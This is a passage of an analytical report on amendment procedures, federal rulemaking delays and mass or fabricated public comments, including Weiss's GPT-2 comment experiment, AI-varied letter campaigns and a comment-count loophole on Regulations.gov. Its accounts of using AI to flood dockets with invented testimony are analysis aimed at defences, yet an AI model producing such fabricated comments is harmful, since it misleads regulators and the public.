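Justice Arthur Kelsey, writing for the majority, reasoned that an election includes the whole period in which people cast ballots. Early voters had lost their chance to choose delegates based on their views of the amendment. The legislature had put 63 proposals to voters since 1971, and the state could not point to one that lawmakers had first approved after voting had started. Chief Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the majority had broadened the meaning of "election" in a way that conflicted with Virginia and federal law, according to Virginia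 Lawyers Weekly (2026).

The dissent's reading of the word is legally reasonable, but it would leave the rule with very little force. The state's lawyer accepted that the legislature could act at any time before Election Day, so lawmakers could approve a proposal on Monday and Tuesday's election would meet the requirement. A party with good software would benefit, because it could have the amendment, the new map and the advertisements ready at once, while opponents were still reading the text.

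An older version of Virginia's constitution would have prevented this, because from 1870 it required the state to publish a proposed amendment three months before the intervening election. The drafters of the 1971 constitution removed that requirement, partly because they were unsure what would count as publication, and instead added a 90-day wait before the referendum. The wait gives voters time to study the text before the referendum, but not before they elect the delegates who decide whether to hold one.

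The amendment's supporters missed the start of voting by six weeks, which delayed them by at least two years. Virginia next elects its House of Delegates in November 2027, so the same proposal cannot reach voters again before 2028, after the congressional elections it was meant to affect.

The court ruled only after the referendum because a 1912 precedent bars judges from stopping an amendment while the process is under way. About 3.1 million people therefore voted on a proposal that was already invalid. Kutner (2026) reported in *Judge whose opinion killed Virginia’s mid-decade redistricting effort up for reelection* that Kelsey is now seeking another term. In Virginia, the legislature elects the judges. Senator Scott Surovell, a Democrat, called the ruling "very disappointing" for his caucus but noted that four justices had signed it. Gatekeepers may become more cautious if they need the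 votes of the people they have just blocked.

### Missed notices and urgent votes

Iowa and Pennsylvania still require officials to publish proposals before the intervening election, and in both states a clerical failure has forced an amendment to start over. Iowa's secretary of state did not publish a gun-rights amendment in time for the 2018 election. Legislators had to approve it twice more, and it reached voters in 2022 instead of 2020. In 2021 Pennsylvania's Department of State admitted that it had not advertised an amendment that would have let adults sue over sexual abuse they suffered as children. The official in charge resigned, and the legislature had to start again. These delays served no purpose, since the proposals had majorities and nobody had asked for more time. Automatic reminders would probably have prevented both, so software can make a slow procedure more reliable without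 shortening the required wait.

Finland allows its parliament to skip the election if five-sixths of those voting declare a proposal urgent and two-thirds then approve it. Parliament can use the same route to pass a law that departs from the constitution without changing its text. It did so in July 2024 with a law that let border guards turn away asylum seekers arriving from Russia, which passed by 167 votes to 31, two more than the 165 needed for five-sixths.

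This route replaces a fixed wait with the time it takes to reach agreement, so a fear shared by almost every party can remove the wait. Finland's threshold still gives a small opposition some power, because 34 of 198 votes could have stopped the border law.

### Hungary's single vote

In Hungary, a two-thirds majority in parliament can change the constitution in one vote. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its allies won 68 per cent of the seats in 2010 with about 53 per cent of the party-list vote. In April 2011 they adopted a new constitution, 35 days after introducing it. Two years later, after the Constitutional Court had struck down some provisions on procedural grounds, the same majority put many of them into the constitution, where the court could no longer strike them down for their content.

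Orbán's opponents now benefit from the rule. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won its own two-thirds majority in April 2026. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, a limit that applies retroactively to Orbán (Bayer, 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). On 4 July the government submitted an amendment to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's side had put in office (Qazinform, *Hungarian parliament votes to remove president as sweeping constitutional reform begins*). Parliament approved it nine days later by 139 votes to 6, with 133 needed. Fidesz boycotted the vote.

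Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* counts the amendment to remove Hungary's president as the seventeenth to a constitution that took effect in 2012. Human Rights Watch thought such changes recalled the Fidesz era. András Baka, a former president of Hungary's Supreme Court whose term Orbán's government had cut short, thought the amendment was justified if it led to a new constitutional order. But a quick amendment is easy to undo. A later majority could repeal the term limit, which would allow Orbán to return to office.

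An intervening election would have delayed Fidesz's new constitution until after the election of 2014 and given opponents three years to campaign against it, but might not have prevented its adoption. Fidesz won 133 of the 199 seats that year, exactly the two-thirds it needed, with about 45 per cent of the list vote. By then it had rewritten the electoral law, which did not require a constitutional amendment. The same wait would also bind Magyar, who might have to govern under Orbán's constitution until 2030, because an intervening election protects whatever is already in the constitution, including the work of a government that voters have just removed.

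### Whether harder rules mean fewer amendments

In a 1994 article in the American Political Science Review, Donald Lutz built an index of how hard constitutions are to amend. He scored each step of a procedure, such as a larger majority, a second vote or a referendum, and added up the scores. The US Constitution scored 5.10, making it the second hardest to amend among the countries he compared, after Yugoslavia's. He found that places amended their constitutions less often when the procedure was harder and more often when the text was longer.

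In 2015, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned how much the rule matters. They argued that countries differ in their "amendment culture", meaning how willing people are to change the constitution whatever the issue. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and found that this predicted the current amendment rate better than the formal difficulty of amendment did.

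Virginia fits their argument. Its procedure requires two votes, an election and a referendum, yet voters ratified 54 amendments in about half a century, while the US Constitution gained two. But past amendment rates are an imperfect measure of culture, because a country that keeps its old procedure when it adopts a new constitution will tend to keep its old rate.

These studies also measure how often constitutions change, but a rule meant to slow people down should be judged partly by how long each change takes. Sweden's last parliament left seven amendment packages pending, and the rule made all of them wait for an election. All seven then passed their second vote in November 2026, while the parties were still negotiating over who would be prime minister.

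### Changing the meaning instead

A government can also avoid the amendment procedure by reinterpreting the existing text. Amending Japan's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber and a referendum, and it has not been amended since it took effect in 1947. In July 2014 Shinzo Abe's cabinet announced a new interpretation of Article 9, which renounces war, so that Japanese forces could help defend an ally under attack. Parliament passed laws to implement it the following year. Courts can also give an old clause a new meaning, and neither route requires an election.

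The delay also ends once an amendment has granted a power. Sweden's new citizenship clause takes effect in January 2027, but an ordinary law will specify which crimes can lead to loss of citizenship, according to Gulf News' *Sweden amends constitution to allow revoking citizenship of dual nationals*. The Riksdag can pass that law, and later widen it, without another election. Officials could then use AI to draft laws or decide cases as fast as they liked under a clause that two parliaments had to approve.

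## Notice-and-comment rulemaking

Most American statutes leave the details to agencies, which normally have to fill them in through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Work takes up most of the time in this procedure, but some stages are fixed waiting periods and others require someone's consent.

### From statute to binding rule

In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation (DOT) that regulates vehicle safety, proposed new lighting standards for driverless vehicles, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. It can do this because Congress long ago gave the department power to set vehicle safety standards. An agency has to wait for both chambers and the president to agree on such a statute, but it can then write rules under it for decades.

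Staff then study the problem, estimate costs and benefits, and draft the text. If the rule is significant, they send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. An executive order gives that office up to 90 days to review it, with extensions. The 90 days start only when the agency formally submits the draft, so months of informal talks don't count. Formal review typically lasts 60 days but may last 120 or longer, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Review has no minimum length, so the office could approve a draft overnight if nobody objected.

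NHTSA's proposal would drop the requirement for a manual turn-signal control in vehicles that only a computer can drive, and would let them carry cyan lamps to warn other road users. The public had about a month to comment, until 26 November. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period. An executive order recommends 60 days in most cases, but agencies often allow less. The D.C. Circuit said in 2019 that 30 days is generally the shortest period that lets people respond properly to substantial changes.

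By 2 November NHTSA had received about 30 comments. Maxim Vovenko wrote that drivers who recognise a driverless car may cut in front of it because they expect it to brake. An agency should answer such a comment, because if he is right the lamps could cause dangerous driving. Courts require replies only to material comments, and an agency may answer similar ones together.

Most final rules can take effect no sooner than 30 days after the agency publishes them, or 60 days for major rules. Some statutes set longer waits, such as the minimum of 180 days that normally applies to vehicle safety standards. The 30-day wait does not apply to rules that relieve a restriction, which could include some of the five changes to space-launch licensing described in ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*. One of those changes would excuse operators from lightning precautions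 during descent when the flight path is clear of the public.

People harmed by the rule can sue. A court can strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The rule usually stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

| Stage | Main source of delay | Length |
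|---|---|---|
| Congress grants authority | agreement time | no set length |
| Drafting and analysis | work time | no set length |
| White House review, before the proposal and again before the final rule | agreement time, some work time | maximum of 90 days, extendable |
| Comment period | fixed wait | no general minimum in statute; 30 to 60 days by custom |
| Reading comments and replying | work time | no set length |
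| Wait before taking effect | fixed wait | minimum of 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Court review | work time | no set length; the rule is usually in force |

An agency can skip the comment period if it has good cause, which a later section covers.

### How long rules take

The 16 rules GAO reviewed took four years on average, but the time varied widely between agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules took just over one year on average, DOT's just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration's seven. About three-fifths of the total time passed before the agencies published their proposals. For example, EPA spent about three years and eight months preparing a proposal on ethylene oxide emissions, then finished the rule in six months. Officials attributed the differences to how complex the subject was, how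 much review the rule needed, and whether managers moved staff to more urgent work.

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes also depend on the starting point. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted from a rule's first listing in the government's regulatory agenda and found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years. Its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that those rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency had also asked for comments before drafting a proposal. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) notes that the extra stage may not cause the delay, because agencies may use it mostly for rules that are already complicated or contentious. The Cato Institute, which counted from the first official notice, found that 46 per cent of rules took less than a year.

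In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had become "ossified". He wrote that from the mid-1970s the courts examined agencies' reasoning more closely, presidents added reviews, and Congress required more analyses. Agencies then took far too long to make rules, or avoided making them by issuing informal guidance. When the Federal Trade Commission began writing general rules in 1962, it usually took one to two years to get from proposal to final rule. McGarity thought an average rule might take five years by 1992.

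*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checks this claim against the notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990.

| | Proposed 1950–75 | Proposed 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
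| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Rulemaking slowed, but about 90 per cent of the later rules became final within two years, and fewer than 1 per cent of all rules took five years or more. The department also proposed over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was weak.

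Their measurements start at the proposal, however, so they miss the stage that took up most of the time in GAO's cases. They also leave out rules that an agency was too discouraged to propose. Interior may not be typical either. According to GAO, the workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, and one standard took 19. Ossification therefore seems to be a real problem at some agencies and a minor one at others.

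Some of the added time went into better explanations. In 1959 the Park Service issued a rule on two national parks in Utah and said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on its rule for signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. Long replies used to be some evidence that officials had thought about the comments, because they took effort to write. They are weaker evidence now that an AI model can write 6,000 words in a minute.

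Potter bases her view that agencies time their rules strategically on a study of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, which she summarises in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to disagree with the agency, and the rules' complexity did not explain the difference. Agencies hurried to finish when the political climate was favourable. If Potter is right, AI would not shorten this kind of delay, but it would let an agency prepare many rules during an unfriendly period and publish them as soon as the climate improved.

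### What changes between proposal and final rule

If the comment stage only adds delay, shortening it would do little harm. One way to check is to measure how much a rule's text changes. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey used software to compare 954 proposed rules with their final versions. He split each rule into obligations, meaning single instructions such as "the operator must inspect the equipment".

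In the final rules, 32 per cent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Agencies dropped about 13,700, modified about 2,050 and added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposals. Between two-fifths and half of the obligations in the final rules were therefore new, depending on whether the 32 per cent includes the modified ones. Agencies hardly ever changed a surviving "must" to a "may" or the reverse. The survival rate was about 57 per cent at the Treasury and 19 per cent at Interior.

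These numbers probably exaggerate the change. The software matched wording, so if an agency thoroughly rewrote a sentence but kept its meaning, the software would count one obligation as removed and another as added. The figures also don't show that comments caused the changes, since White House reviewers, a new administration or the agency's own staff may have asked for them. Potter notes that many scholars have found that agencies rarely change their policies between proposal and final rule. Both findings could be correct if agencies rewrite the text but keep the policy.

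Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the public could have anticipated the change. An agency therefore can't publish a harmless proposal and replace it after the comment period, as Kentucky's legislators did with their sewer bill. It would have to publish the new text and take comments again.

### Drafting rules with AI

ProPublica reported that at DOT's demonstration of Gemini in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 staff that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. One staffer recalled him calling most of the text in preambles, which explain and justify rules, "word salad". The following month Gregory Zerzan, the general counsel who wanted drafts within 20 minutes, told colleagues that the department didn't need even a very good rule. "We want good enough," he said. "We're flooding the zone." By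 then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

Mike Horton, DOT's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. DOT's claim to be leading a government-wide effort may also be exaggerated. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted it, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

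The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations and planned to choose them with its AI Deregulation Decision Tool. The tool was supposed to review about 200,000 regulations, and DOGE wanted to reach its target by January 2026, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Public Citizen. DOGE also presented a tool called SweetREX to the housing department. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, it would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation, and staff would make the final decision. However, the instructions told staff to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case" and to explain any disagreement in a spreadsheet, so keeping a regulation took more work than letting a proposed deletion stand.

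DOGE argued that SweetREX would automate the most time-consuming steps, cut rulemaking time by at least 90 per cent and free lawyers for more valuable work. It estimated that the tool could review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for people. But 36 hours allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment, which would be possible only if most were copies. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish quickly. If so, the tool would save more time than DOGE claimed, provided it did the same job.

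It is doubtful that it would. According to The Daily Beast, a housing department employee said the AI had made several errors, including about whether regulations went beyond the statute. The department replied that it did not intend the tool to replace staff judgement. It is unclear whether the department has written or repealed any rule on SweetREX's recommendation.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo makes a better argument for using AI. He describes EPA's recent change to the national limit on fine particles in the air. EPA took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the Administrative Procedure Act calls for a "concise general statement". Meanwhile, people kept breathing air under the old limit. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies handle this material and help courts and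 the public check the agencies' reasoning. That would speed up both the rulemaking and the checking, whereas Zerzan's plan speeds up only the drafting.

Courts may still be an obstacle, as former federal officials have warned, because the Act requires reasoned decision-making. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, writes that an agency must weigh the relevant factors, justify any model it relied on, and consider and answer comments. He thinks there are reasonable but untested arguments that officials who only proofread a machine's draft don't meet these duties. If judges agreed, officials might have to spend about as much time checking an AI draft as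 they now spend on an ordinary rule.

Using AI to sort comments creates a similar problem. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that labels each comment as supportive, opposed or neutral, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Such labels would suit a vote, but rulemaking isn't one. If the tool recorded Vovenko's comment on the cyan lamps only as "opposed", NHTSA could miss the risk he raised. A court might then strike the rule down for a reason he had already given in his comment.

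Fear of losing in court will slow an agency only if it wants the rule to last. A court may take a year or more to decide, and by then companies may have dismantled equipment that the old rule required. An agency that cares mostly about the months before the decision can accept a high risk of losing.

### How much faster a rule could be

Suppose a rule takes 730 days, of which 180 are waiting periods and 550 are work. The 180 days could be 60 for comments, 60 for White House review and 60 before a major rule takes effect. If AI makes the work *s* times faster, the rule takes 180 + 550/*s* days.

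With *s* = 10, the work takes 55 days and the whole rule takes 235 days, about 3.1 times faster than before. If the work took no time at all, the rule would still take 180 days, about 4.1 times faster than before. Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit how fast the whole job can go.

The legal minimums are much shorter than 180 days. A major rule requires at least 90 days of waiting and an ordinary rule 60, assuming a 30-day comment period, the shortest a court is likely to accept for a substantial change. White House review has no minimum length, so it may add no time.

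| Waiting periods | Total if work is 10 times faster | Speed-up from 730 days | Total if work is instant | Speed-up from 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 235 days | 3.1 times | 180 days | 4.1 times |
| 90 days (major rule, legal minimum) | 145 days | 5.0 times | 90 days | 8.1 times |
| 60 days (ordinary rule, legal minimum) | 115 days | 6.3 times | 60 days | 12.2 times |

Cutting the waits from 180 days to 60 matters little to an agency that works at human speed, because the rule still takes 610 days. For an agency that works ten times faster, the same cut more than halves the total, from 235 days to 115. Agencies once had little reason to shorten customary waits, but as their work speeds up, these become the most valuable waits to cut.

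The tenfold speedup is a guess. If the work went only about 4.3 times faster, as DOT's figures for its software projects imply, the rule would be finished in 307 days, about 2.4 times faster than before. The calculation also assumes that all 550 days were work, which the evidence from GAO and Potter makes unlikely. If officials spent 200 of those days disagreeing or deliberately holding the rule back, and AI made only the other 350 ten times faster, the rule would be finished in 415 days, about 1.8 times faster than before.

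These totals are for a single rule. Waiting periods don't limit how many rules an agency can propose at once, so fifty proposals can share the same 30 days. The flood that Zerzan described had not appeared in the government-wide totals by October 2026, when agencies published 139 proposed rules, compared with 126 in October 2024, according to Leahey (2026) in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*. But 694 comment periods closed that month, about 22 a day, and few citizens' groups could have followed more than a handful of them.

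## Mass and fabricated public comments

An agency must find and answer every significant point in the comments before it can issue a final rule, so outsiders can add to its work by submitting more comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on Regulations.gov, which more than 200 federal agencies use to collect them. The yearly average rose from about 279,000 in 2008–15 to 1.52 million in 2016–25. Most proposals still attract few comments, and a small number of contested proposals account for the growth.

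### Where large numbers come from

| Kind | What happens | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Organised form letters | real people send a text that a campaign wrote | lawful |
| AI-varied letters | real people agree to send a letter, and software words each one differently | generally lawful |
| False names | someone files comments under stolen or invented names | may break state or federal law |
| Inflated counts | someone makes the official counter show more comments than arrived | untested |

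A form letter can be useful. Cyclists once sent the Federal Highway Administration 5,858 identical comments on how to measure states' progress towards transport goals. The comments raised real issues, and the agency discussed them when it issued the final rule. One copy was submitted under the name Elvis Presley. The legal scholar Michael Herz describes the case in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* and argues that the name made no difference because the comment's value came from its content.

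An agency may learn little from a letter even when the person named on it agreed to its use. In 2019 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission said he had been struck by letters from ordinary investors, including a retired teacher and a public servant. Reporters later found that an industry-funded group had organised them. The teacher had signed a letter she didn't write. The rule was about proxy advisers, and the public servant, who had let a public affairs firm use her name, did not know what a proxy adviser was. People had to write each letter in that campaign, but software can now produce a different one for every person who agrees.

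Such letters are mostly legal. Signing them with false names is riskier, but Herz doubts that even this usually breaks federal law. Fraud statutes generally require the victim to lose money or property, and an agency that reads a fake comment loses neither. Making a false statement to the government is a crime only if the falsehood is material, meaning capable of influencing the decision. A random name on a generic letter hardly qualifies, but a false claim to be a research chemist would. New York's impersonation law covers only real people's names and requires an intent to gain a benefit or cause harm.

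The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, took a more cautious view in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). The report warns that false attribution may lead to prosecution under state or federal law. It also notes that the Administrative Procedure Act invites comments from "interested persons", which leaves the status of software-generated text unclear. An inflated count of comments is also a false statement, but on Herz's reasoning it may not be material, since agencies aren't supposed to decide by counting.

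### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press).

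People on both sides of the FCC's net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, according to WNKY's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents each. Some of the marketing firms that were supposed to recruit supporters copied names instead, and one took them from a data breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021)). On the other side, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

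Three of the marketing firms, which were responsible for more than 5.3 million fake comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million to settle with the Attorney General, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021). That is roughly 83 cents a comment. The Attorney General's office did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law. The settlements, which came after Herz's article, show that a state can make it expensive to submit comments under false names, but because the firms settled, no court had to decide his legal arguments.

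The fake comments had little visible effect on the FCC. Members of Congress asked it to postpone the decision because of them, but it refused, saying that the content of comments mattered, not the signatures. It repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two. Opponents sued and at first objected to the comment process, but they dropped that objection from their main briefs. Herz saw no sign that the fakes had influenced the FCC. He wrote that if the FCC acted in bad faith, it did so by making up its mind before the comment period, in which case honest comments would have had no more influence than fake ones.

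### Comments that people cannot tell apart

Researchers could identify many of the fake FCC comments because the software that generated them only swapped synonyms, much like Calderoli's amendments in the Italian Senate. One campaign built a sentence from eight parts with three options each, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions with the same structure. *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (Farrell and Schneier, 2021) warned that AI could generate comments without this repeated pattern.

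In October 2019, Max Weiss submitted machine-generated comments to the federal government on Idaho's request for a waiver from the normal rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how he trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on earlier comments and had a program submit its output. Over four days the program filed 1,001 comments, 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 that the site received. Weiss then withdrew them.

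Weiss also asked 108 people, recruited online, to judge whether comments were written by a person or a machine. Even after practising on easier examples, they identified the machine-written comments correctly only 49.63 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Agency staff might have done better, since they could notice an odd claim about Medicaid. But the model that wrote the comments was tiny by today's standards, so officials in 2026 probably face a harder task than Weiss's participants did.

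Many of the machine-written comments also discussed the waiver's effects on coverage and costs, and some described relevant personal experience that the program had invented. Fake comments can therefore contain false information, such as an invented patient's loss of insurance, that an agency may have to investigate, whereas Herz thought they did little harm partly because they contained hardly any information.

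### The South Coast vote

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules that its staff had worked on for nearly two years. The rules would have charged fees starting at $100 on gas furnaces and $50 on gas water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The district expected them to prevent almost 2,500 premature deaths. More than 20,000 messages opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The board usually gets no more than a handful of comments on an agenda item. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five, according to Wilkins in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*.

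The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three had forgotten. He said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, and that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using AI to write theirs. He declined to explain how the messages were produced, citing confidentiality.

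Five replies are too few to give a reliable estimate of how many of the 20,000 messages were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The district said it had too few answers to draw a conclusion. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the letters either, so they may have been ordinary form letters, letters sent under false names, or both.

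The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the messages almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored interview that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but he makes his living from such campaigns. He later described the CiviClick campaign as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, objected to the cost for households. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the messages could have been decisive, but no member has publicly said they were.

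A flood of comments may be more likely to sway a board like this than a federal agency. Some of the board's members are elected officials, who have reason to care how many people are angry. The board also voted to keep the status quo, so it did not have to defend a new rule in court with evidence and reasons. An agency that issues a rule has to do that, and it would lose if its only reason were that most comments supported the rule.

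Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, described a similar campaign against clean air rules in the Bay Area in the Los Angeles Times. An industry-linked group sent dozens of comments through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, and ten residents said they had not sent the messages carrying their names. Nichols called for criminal investigations and supported a state bill to tighten the law. Ohio officials have received comments on energy projects in the names of people who had not authorised them or do not seem to exist, and regulators have done little about it, according to *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

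### A counter that anyone could change

Until September 2026, one person could make a proposal look unpopular on Regulations.gov without writing thousands of letters. A user who attached a file could say that it contained comments from more than one person or organisation, then enter any number up to 999,999, which the site added to the public total.

In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing the loophole on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, whose comment count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They also looked at a White House budget office proposal to change the rules for federal grants. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on it as a measure of public interest. The counter showed 496,606, but the site had published only 164,654.

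The gap between received and published comments can have legitimate causes. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, may publish one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, and agencies hold some comments back for review. In a random sample of 300 proposals, Marcum and Haddad found that the two figures mostly matched. But a maintenance order for a single Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and four published. They couldn't prove that anyone had inflated the received count, but they couldn't think of another explanation.

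On 4 September the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form, and on 10 September it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received. It did not correct the old totals, so the land bureau's proposal still shows more than a million.

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggested that campaigns send one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies, and that published totals include identical comments. A comment counter that treats a joint letter from 10,000 people as one submission is harder to abuse, but it gives campaigns a reason to go back to sending 10,000 separate letters.

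### What it takes to read them

At five minutes per comment, staff would need about 13,700 hours to get through the roughly 164,000 comments published on the grants proposal. That is 6.6 years of work for one person at 2,080 hours a year. Finishing in 60 days would take about 40 people doing nothing else.

If most of the comments are copies, software can group them and staff need to read each distinct text only once.

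| Distinct texts among 164,000 comments | Hours at five minutes each | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,640 (1 per cent) | 137 | 0.07 |
| 16,400 (10 per cent) | 1,367 | 0.7 |
| 82,000 (50 per cent) | 6,833 | 3.3 |
| 164,000 (all) | 13,667 | 6.6 |

A campaign that used to send one letter 164,000 times could now have software word every copy differently. That would move the agency from near the top row of the table to the bottom row, at little extra cost to the campaign. Opponents of a new rule could use this tactic to delay it, and supporters of an existing rule could use it to delay a repeal. The tactic works only as long as the agency feels obliged to have people read the comments.

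Federal purchasing offices already have a version of this problem. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Department of Transportation, said that a request to industry used to bring in maybe 10 responses and now brings in 500 because "everybody puts it in a chatbot", according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. His figures are rough impressions he gave at a conference, and companies bidding for contracts have more reason to respond than the average citizen has to comment on a rule.

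### Defences and what they cost

Grouping duplicate comments is the cheapest defence and burdens honest commenters the least. In 2021, ACUS recommended that the government provide a common tool for finding duplicates. Agencies may then publish one example of each letter, but commenters want to see that their own comment arrived, so ACUS asked agencies to explain how commenters can check. The tool works poorly when AI has varied the wording of each letter. Newer software could group comments by meaning instead, but it might group a letter containing one new fact with thousands that share only its conclusion.

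Identity checks would stop a different kind of abuse. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, and ACUS advised agencies with their own comment sites to consider something similar. CAPTCHAs only test whether a human is present, and AI systems have become much better at passing them. Requiring commenters to prove their identity would be a stronger check. One bankers' association has asked for this and for a ban on anonymous comments, but an employee might then not report a hazard at her own factory. Identity checks also would not address letters that AI has reworded for people who agreed to send them.

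Checking comments after submission preserves anonymity but is slow and patchy, as the five replies to the South Coast district show. ACUS suggested letting people report comments falsely filed in their names, even after the deadline, and have them removed or anonymised. It also asked agencies to flag computer-generated comments as far as feasible, but Weiss's experiment suggests that this is seldom feasible. The meaning of such a flag is also unclear in 2026, when a nurse with a real complaint may have asked a chatbot to write it up.

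AI summaries cut the reading time most, so they will appeal most to agencies that want to move fast. But they may miss a point that the agency had to answer, as with Vovenko's comment on the cyan lamps. If 200 of the 164,000 comments make a new point and the software misses 5 per cent of those, the agency overlooks ten. Spot checks would reveal little, because reading 1,000 comments at random would take 83 hours and turn up, on average, only about one of the 200. In procurement, the Defense Department has told bidders that AI may help analyse their proposals but that officials will make the final judgements. A lawyer quoted by FedScoop worried that the software could still mischaracterise details that matter to those judgements.

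Commenters who know that a machine will read their letters can tailor them to it. A group might do this honestly, by stating its new evidence in the first line, or dishonestly, by submitting thousands of slightly wrong versions of an opponent's best argument to obscure the original.

The last defence is to judge comments by their substance and ignore how many there are. Marcum and Paine note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider volume, and Herz points out that comments would be a terrible opinion poll even if every one were genuine, because commenters are not a representative sample. If officials ignored the numbers, fabricating support would achieve little. They would still have to read enough to find the substance and check claims of fact and experience that a machine may have invented.

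Advocates of public participation object that this defence discards expressions of public views. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation, sees the more than four million comments on a 2014 climate proposal as evidence that people want to take part in government. An article on its site argues that agencies should take such comments more seriously. Free Press, which campaigns on media policy, joined other groups in warning that agencies must not treat comments from the general public like fraudulent ones. They have a point about political appointees, who care how a proposal is received and will look for signs of it. But appointees would learn more from a properly sampled survey than from a comment count, and a campaign could not inflate the survey's results by sending more letters.

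In 2021 ACUS avoided the question of how much weight the number of comments deserves. It returned to the subject of comments in April 2026, when it began looking for consultants, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October it asked the public how agencies should receive, publish and answer comments, with responses due by 28 December. The request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not artificial intelligence by name, as National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026) notes. Any resulting recommendations will not bind agencies.

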